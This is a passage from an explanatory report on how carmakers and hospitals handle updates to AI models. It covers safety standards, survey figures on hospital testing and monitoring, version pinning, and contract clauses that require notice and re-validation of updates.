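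Carmakers can't repeat all their road testing for every release, so they have to argue that some of the old evidence still applies. ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, calls for makers to analyze the impact of each change before making it. UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without supervision, requires a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that is reviewed when the vehicle changes. Driver assistance falls outside its main scope, but the same method could apply. Such a review works well for a change to one warning sound but is much harder for a retrained network, because engineers can't easily tell which situations the change leaves unaffected.

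### How many hospitals test and monitor

The best recent figures come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals, reported in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Among hospitals that used predictive models, about 66% had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients, and 53% monitored most or all of them after deployment. About a third did neither for most of their models, and hadn't tested most of them for bias either. About 51% of the surveyed hospitals responded, and those that pay attention to their software may have been more likely to do so.

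A smaller survey by UPMC (2026), a Pittsburgh health system, had more favourable results. It reports that 92% of organisations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment, though these evaluations range from formal protocols to limited pilots. Only 44% have a dedicated data platform or environment for this work. The survey reached just over two dozen leaders, so each accounts for about four percentage points.

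Neither survey shows how many hospitals retest after an update. A hospital that tested a model once in 2022 could truthfully report having evaluated it, even if the supplier had replaced the model twice since.

Money is probably one reason for the gaps. Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025), a press release about a survey of 182 hospital leaders, puts the median share of 2026 IT and quality budgets going to AI oversight at 4.2%. A small hospital with a dozen models, each updated twice a year, would need 24 re-validations annually. It could not do all of them thoroughly, so it would have to fully test only the most important models and share results with other hospitals for the rest.

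### Pinning a version

A hospital can put off these costs by pinning a model version until it chooses to upgrade. Clinicians keep their habits, and the hospital can test the next version at its own pace. Accuracy can still change, though, because patients and scanners change.

The main drawback of pinning a model is missing repairs. A pinned model keeps its known faults, and its supplier may fix a security hole only in the newest release. The hospital could accept urgent repairs quickly and hold back everything else, but only if the supplier releases the repairs separately.

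Skipping versions saves less than it seems to. A hospital that updates its model once a year instead of quarterly runs one test instead of four, but it has to deal with a year's changes at once. Staff have more to relearn each time, and if the new version performs worse, it is harder to find out which change was responsible.

The hospital eventually has to switch to a new model version. Badagi and colleagues note that hosted-model providers update and retire models on schedules their customers don't control. If re-validation takes three months and the provider gives six months' notice of retirement, the hospital has three months to spare. With only two months' notice, it must either switch to a version it hasn't finished testing or turn the tool off.

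Delaying an update briefly can help drivers even without testing. Tesla owners found the false braking within a day of the October 2021 release, so anyone who had waited a few days would have avoided the fault. This works only because other people install the update first. If the update is a safety repair, an owner who delays it keeps driving with the defect.

### What to put in the contract

Hospitals can use contracts to require much of what regulators don't. Newswire's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI* recommends that contracts cover notice of changes, version pinning and re-validation after a material update. It also reports that six in ten AI contracts don't require formal re-validation when a model changes significantly, though it is a press release, so the figure is only a rough guide.

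A notice clause should require the version number, the date and a list of the cases the new version handles worse or better. It should also define which updates require notice. If the contract requires notice only of "material changes" and lets the supplier decide what is material, the supplier can leave out an update it sincerely considers minor. A measurable test is safer, such as requiring notice whenever more than 1% of results change on an agreed set of cases.

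A hospital's right to delay an update is useful only if the delay can last longer than re-validation and the hospital can run both versions during that time. The contract should therefore give the hospital access to the old version and permission to test the new one. Urgent safety repairs need an exception, with same-day notice and a full explanation soon afterwards.

The right to refuse a new version is the hardest for a hospital to get, because a supplier with 100 customers can't maintain a different version for each indefinitely and would reasonably charge for trying. A more realistic clause would let the hospital stay on the old version for a fixed period, then end the contract without penalty if the new one fails a test that both sides agreed on in advance. Large hospital groups can probably negotiate this, but small hospitals may have to buy jointly to get it.

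If the product runs on another company's model, the supplier can't safely promise more notice than it receives. A hospital should ask which model the product uses, whether the supplier has pinned it to a fixed version, and how much warning the model's provider must give before retiring it.
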